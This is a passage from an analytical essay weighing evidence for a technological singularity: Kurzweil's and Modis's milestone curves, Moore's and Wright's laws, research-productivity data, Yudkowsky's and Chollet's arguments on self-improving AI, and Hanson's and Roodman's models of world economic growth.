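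In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), Kurzweil agreed with much of this, including that an exponential is smooth and looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a single moment. He said the metaphor referred to the event horizon of a black hole, which an outsider can hardly see past even though densities there are finite, so it did not depend on infinity. His book had likewise predicted growth rates that would remain finite but be so extreme that they "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". He also repeated that nobody should extend the log-log line.

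Kurzweil argued that smooth growth can still transform the world, and gave the internet as an example. When its forerunner, the Arpanet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 20, 40 and 80 million. The two periods look identical on a logarithmic plot, but the later growth changed life and work for much of the world.

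This is a good reply to Kelly. The important point may be a threshold in the world, such as when enough people use the internet for shops to move online, and a curve can cross it without a kink. But the curve doesn't show where the threshold is, so someone has to find it by studying the technology and its users. For self-improving machines, this means going back to the causal argument.

Kelly may since have moved in the same direction. He republished his essay on Substack, where a commenter objected in early 2026 that the singularity had always been about sudden changes in how a system is organized, not about rates. Someone who appears to be Kelly agreed in a reply, admitted confusing the singularity with an intelligence explosion, and wrote that a change of that kind could come "any day now".

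### Modis's rival curve

Modis used nearly the same data to reach the opposite conclusion. He wanted to measure how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. Since nobody knows how to do this directly, Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 canonical milestones are equally important. The complexity that milestone *i* adds is therefore

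ΔCᵢ = I / ΔTᵢ

where I is the same constant for all of them and ΔTᵢ is the time to the next milestone. This "complexity" is just the gap on Kurzweil's vertical axis turned upside down, so it adds no new measurement.

Modis plotted it against the number of the milestone, from 1 to 28, instead of against time. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that describes the growth rate of a logistic, which rises to a peak and then falls. The logistic fitted better, with a confidence level of 70% against 30%, but those figures don't rule out either curve. He later wrote in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024) that the two describe the data about equally well except for the most recent point. Whether the data pointed to an explosion or a slowdown therefore depended on a single gap, the 45 years or so from the cluster of nuclear energy, the transistor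 and DNA to the internet.

The two forecasts were nevertheless very different. In the exponential version, each gap between milestones is 47% as long as the one before, starting with 13.4 years. The gaps therefore add up to 13.4/(1 − 0.47), or about 25 years, so a curve that is exponential in the milestone number is hyperbolic in time. Modis pointed out that, under the exponential, anyone still alive in 2026 would have seen all the change that could ever happen, which he considered absurd and took as another reason to prefer the logistic. The logistic put the peak around 1990 and the next milestone in 2038, with longer and longer gaps afterwards. He later gave the date of that milestone as 2033, 38 years after his internet milestone of 1995.

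The exponential forecast has failed. According to Modis's later count, it predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, each as important as the transistor or the internet, and he saw none. An opponent might propose the smartphone or gene editing for one of the earlier dates, but could hardly find two more such events in 2020 and 2021. This is evidence against one way of extending the milestone data, but weaker evidence against Kurzweil's own forecasts, which allow decades of finite growth.

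Modis's preferred curve, the logistic, has been more accurate than the exponential, though still not very accurate. His update to the 2002 paper suggested that the milestone forecast for around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he decided that the milestone was AI and had already arrived in 2023. On that reading, the logistic forecast was ten years too late and the exponential one about fourteen years too early. The 28-year gap before this milestone was shorter than the previous gap of about 45 years, so the milestones were still getting closer together.

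For the new paper, Modis dropped the milestones before the domestication of fire, added 25 from ChatGPT after checking and editing them, and fitted the curve again. The new fit predicts the next milestone between 2050 and 2052 and moves the peak from about 1990 to about the present. His predicted slowdown, like the singularity in Kelly's essay, has therefore so far stayed close to the time of writing. He says the fit depends heavily on the six milestones since the Renaissance, which are very few data points for a curve with three adjustable parameters.

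Years earlier, Modis had written, over an editor's vehement objections, that recent milestones might only seem crowded together. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether anyone would think so in a thousand years. He now argues that people don't forget the most important events, least of all within a few centuries. That is reasonable for printing or the steam engine, but it doesn't settle whether AI in 2023 is as important. So far, only Modis himself has judged whether his forecast came true.

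### Where the dates come from

Kurzweil's best-known date for the singularity, 2045, doesn't come from the milestone chart. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his calculation. He appears to have extended trends in computer hardware and combined them with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society.

In his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil repeats his 1999 prediction that AI will reach human level by 2029. According to Penguin's summary, he expects AI to exceed human intelligence by the end of this decade and to become superintelligent during the 2030s. By 2045, he expects people to connect their brains directly to AI and enhance their intelligence a millionfold, which he now calls the singularity. A Cato Institute review describes the book's law of accelerating returns as the claim that information technologies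 get exponentially better and cheaper. Anyone can measure the price and speed of a computer, which is not true of the importance of a milestone.

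## Moore's law and the missing feedback loop

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a computer chip was doubling at regular intervals. His rule is usually stated as a doubling about every two years. Smaller transistors are faster and cheaper, so people soon applied "Moore's law" to the price of computing as well. According to *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015), the price of a transistor fell by an average of 39% a year for almost four decades, which made transistors roughly a hundred million times cheaper.

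Kurzweil's curve in *The Singularity Is Near* shows how many calculations per second a thousand dollars could buy, from the electromechanical calculators of around 1900 through relays, vacuum tubes and transistors to integrated circuits. He sees these technologies as successive S-curves and expects three-dimensional circuits to replace flat chips, so his forecast doesn't require transistors to keep shrinking. His line bends slightly upward on a semi-log plot. Farmer and Lafond mention other studies that found superexponential improvement in computers over long periods, and suggest that Moore's law may be a good approximation only for 50 years or less.

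Prices and speeds are much firmer data than milestones. But the five successive technologies all belong to the history of the computer, and a single case can't show whether such trends usually continue.

### Tests on other technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six proposed laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each technology, they fitted the laws to data up to some past year and compared the forecasts with what happened next. In their general form of Moore's law, cost falls by a constant percentage every year. In Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage every time cumulative production doubles. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's close behind. A law that combined time and production fitted the past well but forecast so badly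 that they dropped it.

The errors grew steadily with the length of the forecast. For electricity from home solar panels, the forecast based on data up to 2009 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, or a factor of two either way. The forecast for 2030 was 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, or a factor of about five.

Farmer and Lafond then built a model that could say in advance how wrong a forecast was likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with a drift:

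y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In the model, the log cost changes each year by a fixed amount μ, which is negative for an improving technology, plus a random shock n. The shocks don't fade, so they add up. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, removed 13 that showed no clear improvement, and made 6,391 forecasts for the rest. Each forecast looked up to 20 years ahead and used only the previous five yearly changes in cost. The average squared error grew roughly in proportion to τ + τ²/5, where τ is the number of years ahead. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from errors in estimating μ. Once they allowed for good and bad years to come in runs, the model's predicted errors matched the actual errors well.

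For a technology that improves as fast as the transistor, errors of this kind amount to only a few years of progress. With the transistor's drift and volatility, their formula gives an expected price fall of about 150-fold over ten years. There are roughly two chances in three that this forecast is right to within a factor of three, which is a little over two years of progress at that pace. Over twenty years, the expected fall is about 22,000-fold and the likely error is a factor of six, or less than four years of progress.

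This is the best defence of extending technology trends, and it is strong because it rests on thousands of forecasts instead of one well-chosen line. But Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies, including nuclear power, which became more expensive, and a forecaster in the past could not have known which ones to leave out. They report that removing various other data sets made little difference. Beyond eleven years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though they had few data for such long periods. Kurzweil, writing in 2005 about 2045, was looking twice as far ahead as their longest forecasts.

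The tests also don't show why costs fall. If the price of a chip halves whenever cumulative production doubles, and cumulative production doubles every two years, then the price halves every two years, and Moore's law and Wright's law fit equally well. Nagy and colleagues found that production had grown roughly exponentially for nearly all of their technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) adds that the two laws' forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. The forecasts would differ clearly only if production growth sped up or slowed down sharply, and the database contains few such cases. So the success of Moore's law in these tests is evidence about periods in which whatever drives the improvement keeps growing at its usual pace.

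### Eighteen times as many researchers

The effort to improve chips grew along with their density. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

For their 2017 working paper, the economists collected the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, and divided it by the wage of highly skilled workers to find how many researchers the money could have hired. This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing by about 35% a year. Other ways of counting the industry's research give increases of 8- to 26-fold. The result could be too high if the early figures leave out firms that have since been forgotten, so they looked for such firms. But if chipmakers borrowed ideas from other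 sciences, the true increase in effort would be even larger.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, object to counting each year's 35% growth as the same number of ideas. The definition matters because doubling every two years multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million over that period, so the number that each researcher added rose enormously. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this and say that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. Their definition is the useful one for the singularity argument, which is about whether exponential growth will continue, speed up or slow down.

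Their model makes the point precise:

(dA/dt)/A = αS/A^β

Here A is the number of transistors on a chip, S is research effort and α is a constant. The left side is the percentage growth rate. The exponent β sets how quickly growth becomes harder as A rises. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers could keep exponential growth going forever. Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2 by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity, about 7%, by the 35% yearly growth in transistors. Each doubling then takes about 15% more research than the one before. For the US economy as a whole they put β at 3.4, so each doubling of productivity takes roughly ten times as much research as the last.

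By this measure, chips are a mild case of diminishing returns. Research productivity fell so far because the industry made so many doublings, which it could fund because customers were willing to pay for more and more research to get better chips. If the industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, the doubling time in this model would have grown from two years to four by the sixth doubling. Moore's law was a straight line on a semi-log plot because research effort grew about as fast as the difficulty.

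### Chollet's argument for linear progress

In a 2012 blog post, *The Singularity is not coming*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that exponentially growing resources produce linear progress, because the first people in a field make the easy discoveries. The number of scientists grew about tenfold in 50 years, and computers became about a million times faster between 1960 and 2012. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more from 1940 to 1990 than in the 50 years before, and that the stock of useful algorithms had become only a few times better.

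Chollet supported this with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random cost in effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another, and each spends 100 points of effort on the discoveries that bring the most impact. On average, the first researcher achieved a total impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet called this decline exponential and built it into a second model, of an AI that researches AI. Each discovery speeds up the search for the next, but is worth less than the last by a constant factor. The AI's total knowledge then approaches a ceiling, its speed stops rising, and its progress falls toward zero unless it gets exponentially more computing power.

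But the simulation doesn't support the second model. In an exponential decline, each researcher's score would be the same fraction of the previous researcher's, but here the second scored 39% of the first's total and the third 79% of the second's. When discoveries are spread evenly in this way, total impact grows roughly with the square root of total effort until the pool runs low, which gives scores of 816, 338 and 259 for the first three researchers. Under this rule, exponentially growing effort still produces exponentially growing results, at half the growth rate. An AI whose research speed rose in proportion to its total discoveries would make linear progress until the pool ran low, rather than exploding or stagnating.

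Chollet later added a note that a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen provides data to support his argument. Bloom and colleagues confirmed that inputs rise steeply in one field after another. But their chip data contradict the other half of his claim, because an 18-fold rise in effort went with about a three-million-fold rise in output, and that growth was exponential throughout. Chollet could answer that more transistors do not amount to more understanding, and that he meant the real importance of discoveries. The disagreement is then about how to measure progress, and there is no agreed scale for the importance of discoveries. Chollet himself admitted that he had no data for the model and told readers to treat it as "something you've read on a random blog".

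### Researchers who run on the chips

Bloom's study and Chollet's post are about human researchers, but a singularity forecast is about the period after machines take over some or all of the research. Yudkowsky thinks the usual reading of Moore's law is wrong about that period.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recalls a conversation with Kurzweil about a chart on which a $1,000 computer equals one human brain, later a thousand brains and later still a billion, all on the same trend line. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend set by human engineers past the point where minds existed with a billion times more computing power than a human brain. Kurzweil replied that such minds were what would keep Moore's law going, and suggested that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as the machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky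 notes that Kurzweil answered on the spot and may have changed his mind since.

Yudkowsky objects that the pace of Moore's law depends on how fast the engineers think. The graph records progress made by human brains running at a constant speed, and researchers who think faster should produce a faster Moore's law. Minds running a million times faster than ours, for example, could do all the thinking done between the birth of Socrates and the death of Turing in about 21 hours, so it would be odd to expect them to need another eighteen months for their next chip. For progress to stay on the old line, the problem would have to become much harder just when machines began to work on it, and by just enough to offset their extra speed.

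In Solomonoff's example, the chip researchers are themselves programs, and successive doublings take 2, 1, ½, ¼, … years, for a total of 4 years. Yudkowsky does the same calculation with a first doubling of 18 months and reaches infinity after 36 months.

Bloom's finding contradicts the example's assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of research, but the correction is small. If each doubling takes 15% more research than the one before but the researchers work twice as fast, it takes about 57% as long. All the doublings together then take 2/(1 − 0.574), or about 4.7 years. Replacing S with something proportional to A turns Bloom's model into dA/dt = kA^(2 − β), so the growth exponent p falls only from 2 to 1.8.

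The table shows the length of each doubling, in years, for four cases. In the last column, a tenth of the original research time is also spent on work that faster computers can't speed up.

| Doubling | Fixed number of people | Programs, constant difficulty (Solomonoff) | Programs, difficulty rising as Bloom found | The same, with a tenth that can't speed up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
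| 2nd | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 6th | 4.0 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| 11th | 8.0 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.8 |
| All doublings | never ends | 4.0 | 4.7 | never ends |

Doublings get shorter whenever β is below 1, that is, when doubling the speed of chips takes less than double the research. Chips have easily met this condition, even if one counts only Intel's research, which rose 347-fold according to Bloom and colleagues. That count greatly exaggerates the rise, because Intel did only a tiny share of the industry's research in 1971. The conclusion also holds if researchers get in one another's way. If doubling the number of researchers raises their output by a factor of only 1.7, and β is re-estimated on that basis, the doublings fit into just under six years. So, at least for chips, the 18-fold rise that some people cite as proof against an explosion is evidence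 for one. But if β were 3.4, the economy-wide figure, each doubling would take about five times as long as the one before, and self-improvement would soon slow almost to a halt.

The last column shows a more serious threat. Thorstad takes the point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues that if nine-tenths of a process can run faster and the rest can't, the whole can become at most ten times faster. In the example, the doublings shorten to about half a year and then lengthen again, because the difficulty keeps rising after the speed of research has nearly levelled off. Progress is still 64-fold in under six years, but there is no finite-time singularity. In chipmaking, the slow part would include physical experiments and building factories. Ord argues more generally that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the time needed for each round of the feedback loop shrinks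 towards zero.

Solomonoff's example also assumes that programs speed up in proportion to improvements in chips. That was a natural assumption in 1985, but Yudkowsky notes that the trend in serial speed, the rate at which a processor carries out successive steps, broke down in 2004, while transistor density kept rising. Since then, extra transistors have mainly allowed computers to do more things at once, which helps programs less if their steps must run in order.

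### Yudkowsky's other evidence

Yudkowsky thinks an AI would gain more by improving its algorithms than by waiting years for the next generation of chips, so he doesn't base his own forecast on chips. He uses the folded-in Moore's law, in which progress in chips speeds up the chips' designers, because faster minds are easier to imagine than smarter ones. He wants to know the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further an AI improves when it puts its gains in computing power, speed or algorithms back into improving itself.

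Yudkowsky compares this return to the multiplication factor of a nuclear reactor, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces through fission. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, the factor reached 1.0006 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the factor had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Fermi knew this from the physics, but someone who kept adding uranium with only a graph of the neutron count would have had no warning that growth could speed up so sharply. Yudkowsky says he offers the reactor as a simple illustration, not as an argument by analogy. He is right to be careful, because the example shows that smooth curves can mislead but not that AI has a similar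 threshold.

His main evidence for high returns comes from human evolution. Natural selection did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it had taken to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. If better brains became much harder to find, he argues, the later step should have taken far longer. Selection is also much slower than human design. By his figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 3% takes some 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000, whereas a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

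Yudkowsky calls his short version of the evolutionary argument "incredibly oversimplified" and discusses two weaknesses in it. Selection for intelligence was probably growing stronger over the period, which could hide diminishing returns, as rising research budgets did for chips. Much of the gap between people and chimpanzees may also come from a single change, the ability to build up knowledge over generations, which an AI trained on human knowledge would not gain a second time. The fossil record is therefore evidence against very steep diminishing returns, but it can't provide anything like Bloom's β.

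The evidence from chess is mixed. Exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains in Elo ratings, but better algorithms have also raised ratings. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, had a rating of about 2,700 and ran at 11.8 billion operations a second. The later program Deep Rybka 3 had a rating of 3,202 at 2.4 billion operations a second, about a fifth of the speed. With a gap of 500 points, the stronger player should score about 95% against the weaker. This improvement, much of it produced by a small community of enthusiasts, counts against Chollet's view that algorithms hardly advance.

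The overall record of science gives Yudkowsky's side less support. The number of scientific papers doubles about every 27 years, but he doubts that the world changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He suspects that adding researchers reduces what each contributes, for social reasons, but he also mentions that later discoveries may be harder. The difference matters because machines might avoid the social problem but would still face the harder discoveries. Output per researcher would fall under either explanation, so figures for it, including Bloom's, can't be used to distinguish between them.

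Yudkowsky argues that the cases on his list describe different parts of the same process, and that a good model should reproduce all of them at once. The list doesn't lead to one general law of returns, and he doesn't claim that it does. But a model pessimistic enough to rule out an explosion shouldn't imply that human engineers could never have achieved Moore's law. Many simple versions of Chollet's argument fail this test.

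### Hanson's demand for precedent

The economist Robin Hanson, who debated these questions with Yudkowsky in 2008, distrusts the whole approach because he thinks it is far too easy to invent new mechanisms and abstractions. He argues that a concept should work on familiar cases before anyone relies on it for unfamiliar ones. He prefers what psychologists call the outside view, which means, for example, estimating how long this year's Christmas shopping will take from how long it took last year rather than from a detailed plan. In experiments, people who imagine the details of a project tend to become more optimistic and less accurate.

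Yudkowsky replies with the Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But when the US central bank tried to use this relationship to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the relationship shifted. It had held only under the old policy. Yudkowsky thinks Moore's law likewise held for researchers with human brains, and that predicting what would happen with different researchers requires a model of the causes.

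He also complains that everyone who takes the outside view picks a different set of precedents. Kurzweil picks Moore's law, Hanson picks earlier jumps in economic growth such as the one farming brought, and one online commenter picked beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have all been wrong so far. Past shopping trips resemble one another far more than any of these cases resembles self-improving AI.

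Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky defends a steady continuation of present trends. Based on his precedents, Hanson expects a sudden change to an economy that doubles within weeks or months, which he attributes to computers running copies of human minds. Yudkowsky objects that this considers only the number of minds. He argues that faster, larger or better-designed minds would matter more, since no number of chimpanzees can do the work of one person. Hanson answers that he left those effects out of his model to keep it simple, not because he thought them negligible.

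Hanson's demand was fair when Yudkowsky was writing, because terms such as "difficulty" and "knowledge" had no measurements behind them. Bloom and colleagues have since supplied part of the missing evidence. They tracked research effort, an observable quantity, over decades and found how much work each doubling took, which a graph of transistor counts alone doesn't reveal. That meets Hanson's standard for a useful abstraction and supports Yudkowsky's view that the curve had a cause that could change. It doesn't support his more specific expectation that an AI will either get stuck or break through into a rapid explosion, perhaps within months or even days. No familiar case has shown that pattern in minds.

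### Growth so far and growth to come

Thorstad accepts that research can speed up for a while. What he denies is that the evidence shows it can go on doing so until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. His complaint about Chalmers's example from the early days of computing, that one case says little about later returns, extends to Bostrom, who models the growth of intelligence as

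rate of change = optimization power / recalcitrance

where optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. One of Bostrom's reasons to expect low recalcitrance is that the first computer emulation of a human brain would leave room for many quick improvements. Thorstad agrees that it would, but sees no reason why the quick improvements should continue, and notes that Bostrom himself expects diminishing returns to set in.

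Thorstad's explanation is that research resembles fishing in a pond, where the easy fish are caught first no matter who is fishing. After adjusting for inflation, the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. He adds that even a slow decline adds up to a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

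Thorstad is right that machines would also face diminishing returns, but falling progress per hour of research doesn't show that progress will slow unless we also know how fast research hours grow. For chips, each doubling makes the next one 15% harder but also doubles the speed of researchers who run on the chips. After ten doublings, the next one takes four times as much research as the first, and the researchers are a thousand times faster. Thorstad's compounding argument works where β is above 1, as it seems to be for crops and for the economy as a whole. For AI software, estimates of returns to research are direct evidence of whether the argument works.

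Thorstad's point about sustained growth is stronger. The estimate of 0.2 for β comes from 43 years of work on one kind of chip, and it may not hold for the next twenty doublings. He lists several reasons for doubt: transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing them more densely creates heat that is hard to remove, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. He says most forecasters think Moore's law will end this decade or has already ended. If β rose from 0.2 to above 1 near the physical limits, doubling times would stop getting shorter, however fast the researchers were.

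So the chip data don't establish the singularity hypothesis as Thorstad defines it, with machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. But a much smaller advance would still matter a great deal. In the last column of the table, progress speeds up for only six doublings and then slows, which is the kind of levelling off he expects. Computers still become 64 times faster in about a third of the time a fixed number of people would need.

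### Steady growth needs a cause too

The history of chips can't prove that an explosion is coming, because no chip on the graph designed its successor without people. This objection, that human brains stayed constant, is usually directed at forecasts like Solomonoff's, but it also removes the support for assuming that growth will continue at a steady exponential rate. Bloom's model gives constant exponential growth only if research effort grows at a constant rate, which for chips was about 7% a year. Growth would fall below exponential if budgets leveled off, and rise above it if programs took over the research and their speed rose with the chips.

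Forecasts of steady growth remain sound as long as people do most of the research and its funding keeps growing as before. Those conditions held in all the tests by Nagy, Farmer and Lafond, and a sceptic has no good reason to reject a ten-year forecast made under them. Kurzweil's trend line, however, continues straight past the point where a cheap computer equals a billion brains. For the line to stay straight once machines are in charge of the research, β would have to settle at almost exactly 1, about five times its historical value for chips. His forecast of smooth growth is therefore more fragile than a vaguer prediction that the pace will change.

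The line could stay straight without such a coincidence if chipmakers chose to keep progress steady. They have long treated Moore's law as a target, and Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to meet it. Such a company could use AI researchers to reach the same target with a smaller budget instead of going faster. This would last only until a competitor spent the savings on getting ahead.

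## The curve of world economic output

Gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, was about $74 trillion in 2019, twice as much as in 2000. In ancient times a doubling took many centuries. Robin Hanson interprets this speedup as a few long stretches of steady exponential growth with jumps between them. David Roodman, a researcher who studied the question at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, fitted a single curve on which growth keeps accelerating because a bigger economy grows faster.

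Roodman chose output over population because he thinks it is a better guide to how much a society can innovate. Output also kept growing after people began to have fewer children. For most of history, though, the two curves have nearly the same shape. Almost everyone lived close to subsistence, so economists estimate early output by multiplying the population by a fixed income per person. Roodman's figure for 10,000 BC, $1.6 billion, is 4 million people times $400. Any weaknesses in the early population figures therefore carry over to the output curve.

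### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took DeLong's estimates of world output and replaced the oldest with figures from genetic studies, giving 54 data points over two million years. He first fitted a sum of exponentials, in which output from each way of making a living grows at its own constant rate. A new, faster-growing one has little effect on the total until its output is close to that of the old one. Four exponentials matched the data with an average error of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10% and went to infinity in 2004. The exponentials had an advantage in this comparison because they have more adjustable parameters. One of the four, with a doubling time of 58 years, seems only to smooth the change from farming to industry.

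Hanson therefore preferred three exponentials, joined by a formula that lets a changeover be sudden or gradual:

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the contribution of the old mode and y that of the new one. When a = 1, the formula is a plain sum. A large value of a makes the switch abrupt, and a value near zero makes it very slow. The fitted value of a was 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, and 0.094 for industry, which grew up alongside farming and drew on the workers it freed.

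| Mode | Doubling time | Largest contribution from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson suggests that a faster mode of growth may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology, which would explain why it didn't grow at the industrial rate all along.

To forecast the next growth mode, Robin Hanson assumed that it would resemble earlier ones in how much the economy grows before the mode begins and in how much growth then speeds up. Output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under hunting, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. A similar jump from industry's doubling time of 6.3 years would give a doubling time of one to three weeks.

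The dates are much less definite. World output doubled about nine times under hunting and eight under farming, and it has already doubled more than nine times under industry, so by this count the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Counting only each mode's doublings while it was the largest gives 2067 and 2075. Hanson also tried treating the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, which gives 2072 or 2120 depending on the method. The sum of four exponentials gives 1963, 2032, 2066 and 2162. He concluded that a new mode was likely within a century. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), his first announcement, had said 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. The abstract of a later version of the paper says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century.

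That caution is appropriate, since the forecast rests on two transitions in human history and one taken from zoology. Hanson did test the method on the twentieth century, using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the century, and it grew 37-fold. His preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth, because it placed the industrial takeover in 2060 instead of 2020.

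The preferred version can also be checked against recent growth. When two modes contribute equally, the formula puts growth halfway between their rates. In 2020 that would be about 5.5% a year, since industry's own rate is 11% and farming's is close to zero. Output would then double in 12 or 13 years, but the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

### Roodman's single curve

Roodman's model, from 2020, makes the percentage growth rate depend on the size of the economy, Y:

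(dY/dt)/Y = sY^B

Here s is a constant and B equals p − 1, where p is the growth exponent. Growth is therefore exponential at B = 0 and takes the form in Kremer's theory at B = 1. Roodman estimates B at about 0.55 for output since 10,000 BC, which is high enough for a finite-time singularity.

With B = 0.55, a doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 0.68 times as long. If the current doubling takes 20 years, the following ones take 13.7, 9.3, 6.4 and so on. This infinite series adds up to 20/(1 − 0.683), or about 63 years, which ends in 2082 if counted from 2019.

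Roodman's own median date is 2047. It differs because his curve follows the level of output over twelve thousand years, not the latest growth rate. In this formula the time left equals 1/(B × the growth rate), so a date 28 years away requires growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but actual growth had averaged 3.7% since 2000. The curve to 2047 puts output in 2026 about 70% above its 2019 level, whereas steady growth of 4% a year would have added only 32%. Von Foerster's population formula had the same defect, since its totals still looked accurate when its growth rates were already badly wrong.

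Roodman's main technical contribution was to add chance to the equation, since history does not follow a smooth curve. Random shocks constantly push output up or down, and each shock also affects all later growth because growth depends on the size of the economy. A plague that shrinks the economy slows its growth for a long time, while early good luck leads to faster growth later. Starting from the output of 10,000 BC, one of twenty simulated histories exploded before 3000 BC, and others had not by AD 5000. Half of all simulated histories had exploded by 1527. When the simulations start from actual output in 2019, the median year of explosion is 2047, with a 95% margin of error of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never explodes is 1 in 10⁶⁹.

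Such a number depends on the model being right, and the model partly fails a test that Roodman devised. He fitted it to the data up to 1700, simulated many paths to 1820, and found that real output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He repeated this for other dates, 14 in all. If the model were right, the percentiles would be scattered evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next. Instead, 1820, 1870 and 1913 all came out above 90, and the four dates since 1990 all came out low. Under the model, the industrial revolution was too big to be ordinary luck, and recent growth has been too slow and too steady.

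When Roodman posted the full technical paper in 2026, the median was still 2047. Roodman (2026) compares the projection with a conventional forecast in which world growth falls to 2.5% a year or less as population levels off and poor countries catch up with rich ones. He treats the conventional forecast as the inside view and his model as the outside view, a base rate for changes in growth. In his 2020 post, he took the model's infinite output as a sign that the human economy is unstable and might spike or plunge, not as something he expected to happen. In one version of the model, growth uses up natural resources and the explosion turns into a collapse.

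### What the ancient figures can support

The choice between a smooth curve and a few jumps depends heavily on what happened before about 1700. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found very little evidence from that period to support a long hyperbolic trend. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also looked at population estimates that archaeologists derive from radiocarbon dates. He thinks the best-grounded series conflict slightly with the hyperbola, but that nobody really knows how fast premodern economies grew.

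His second objection is that a single jump could produce the good fit. Suppose an economy grows at a constant 0.1% a year throughout the farming era and a constant 3% a year in the industrial era, when it is typically 500 times as large. A line through the two eras' averages would link a 500-fold rise in size to a 30-fold rise in the growth rate, which gives B = log 30/log 500, or 0.55. This is the same as Roodman's estimate, but it would not be evidence of a further acceleration.

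To see whether growth had been accelerating before the jump, Garfinkel ran the regression on population data up to 1700 only. The exponent lay between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, so the data are compatible with steady exponential growth (an exponent of zero) but also with growth that would end in a singularity.

Garfinkel considers several alternatives to the hyperbola. One is Hanson's series of exponentials. In another, each era began with a burst of growth that faded until a breakthrough allowed the next burst. If growth wasn't hyperbolic, he thinks it was most likely irregular within each era, beneath a rough upper limit. He thinks foraging, farming and industrial societies differ too much for one equation with fixed constants to describe them all. Farming societies, for instance, got nearly all their energy from plants and muscles and did almost no organized research.

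Replying under the post, Paul Christiano conceded that much of the early data is close to invention, and showed that the evidence for acceleration depends heavily on the estimate for the year 1. If the economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and had grown at that same rate since 10,000 BC, it would have grown 13,000-fold before the year 1. Nobody believes that, so growth must have accelerated. But if the estimate for the year 1 is too low and the economy only doubled by 1700, the same reasoning gives about hundredfold growth before the year 1, which is plausible, and that evidence disappears. Christiano still favoured continuous acceleration, because a single random process needs fewer assumptions than three separate exponentials, and because growth rates clearly kept rising after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few hundred years would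 look much the same over that period.

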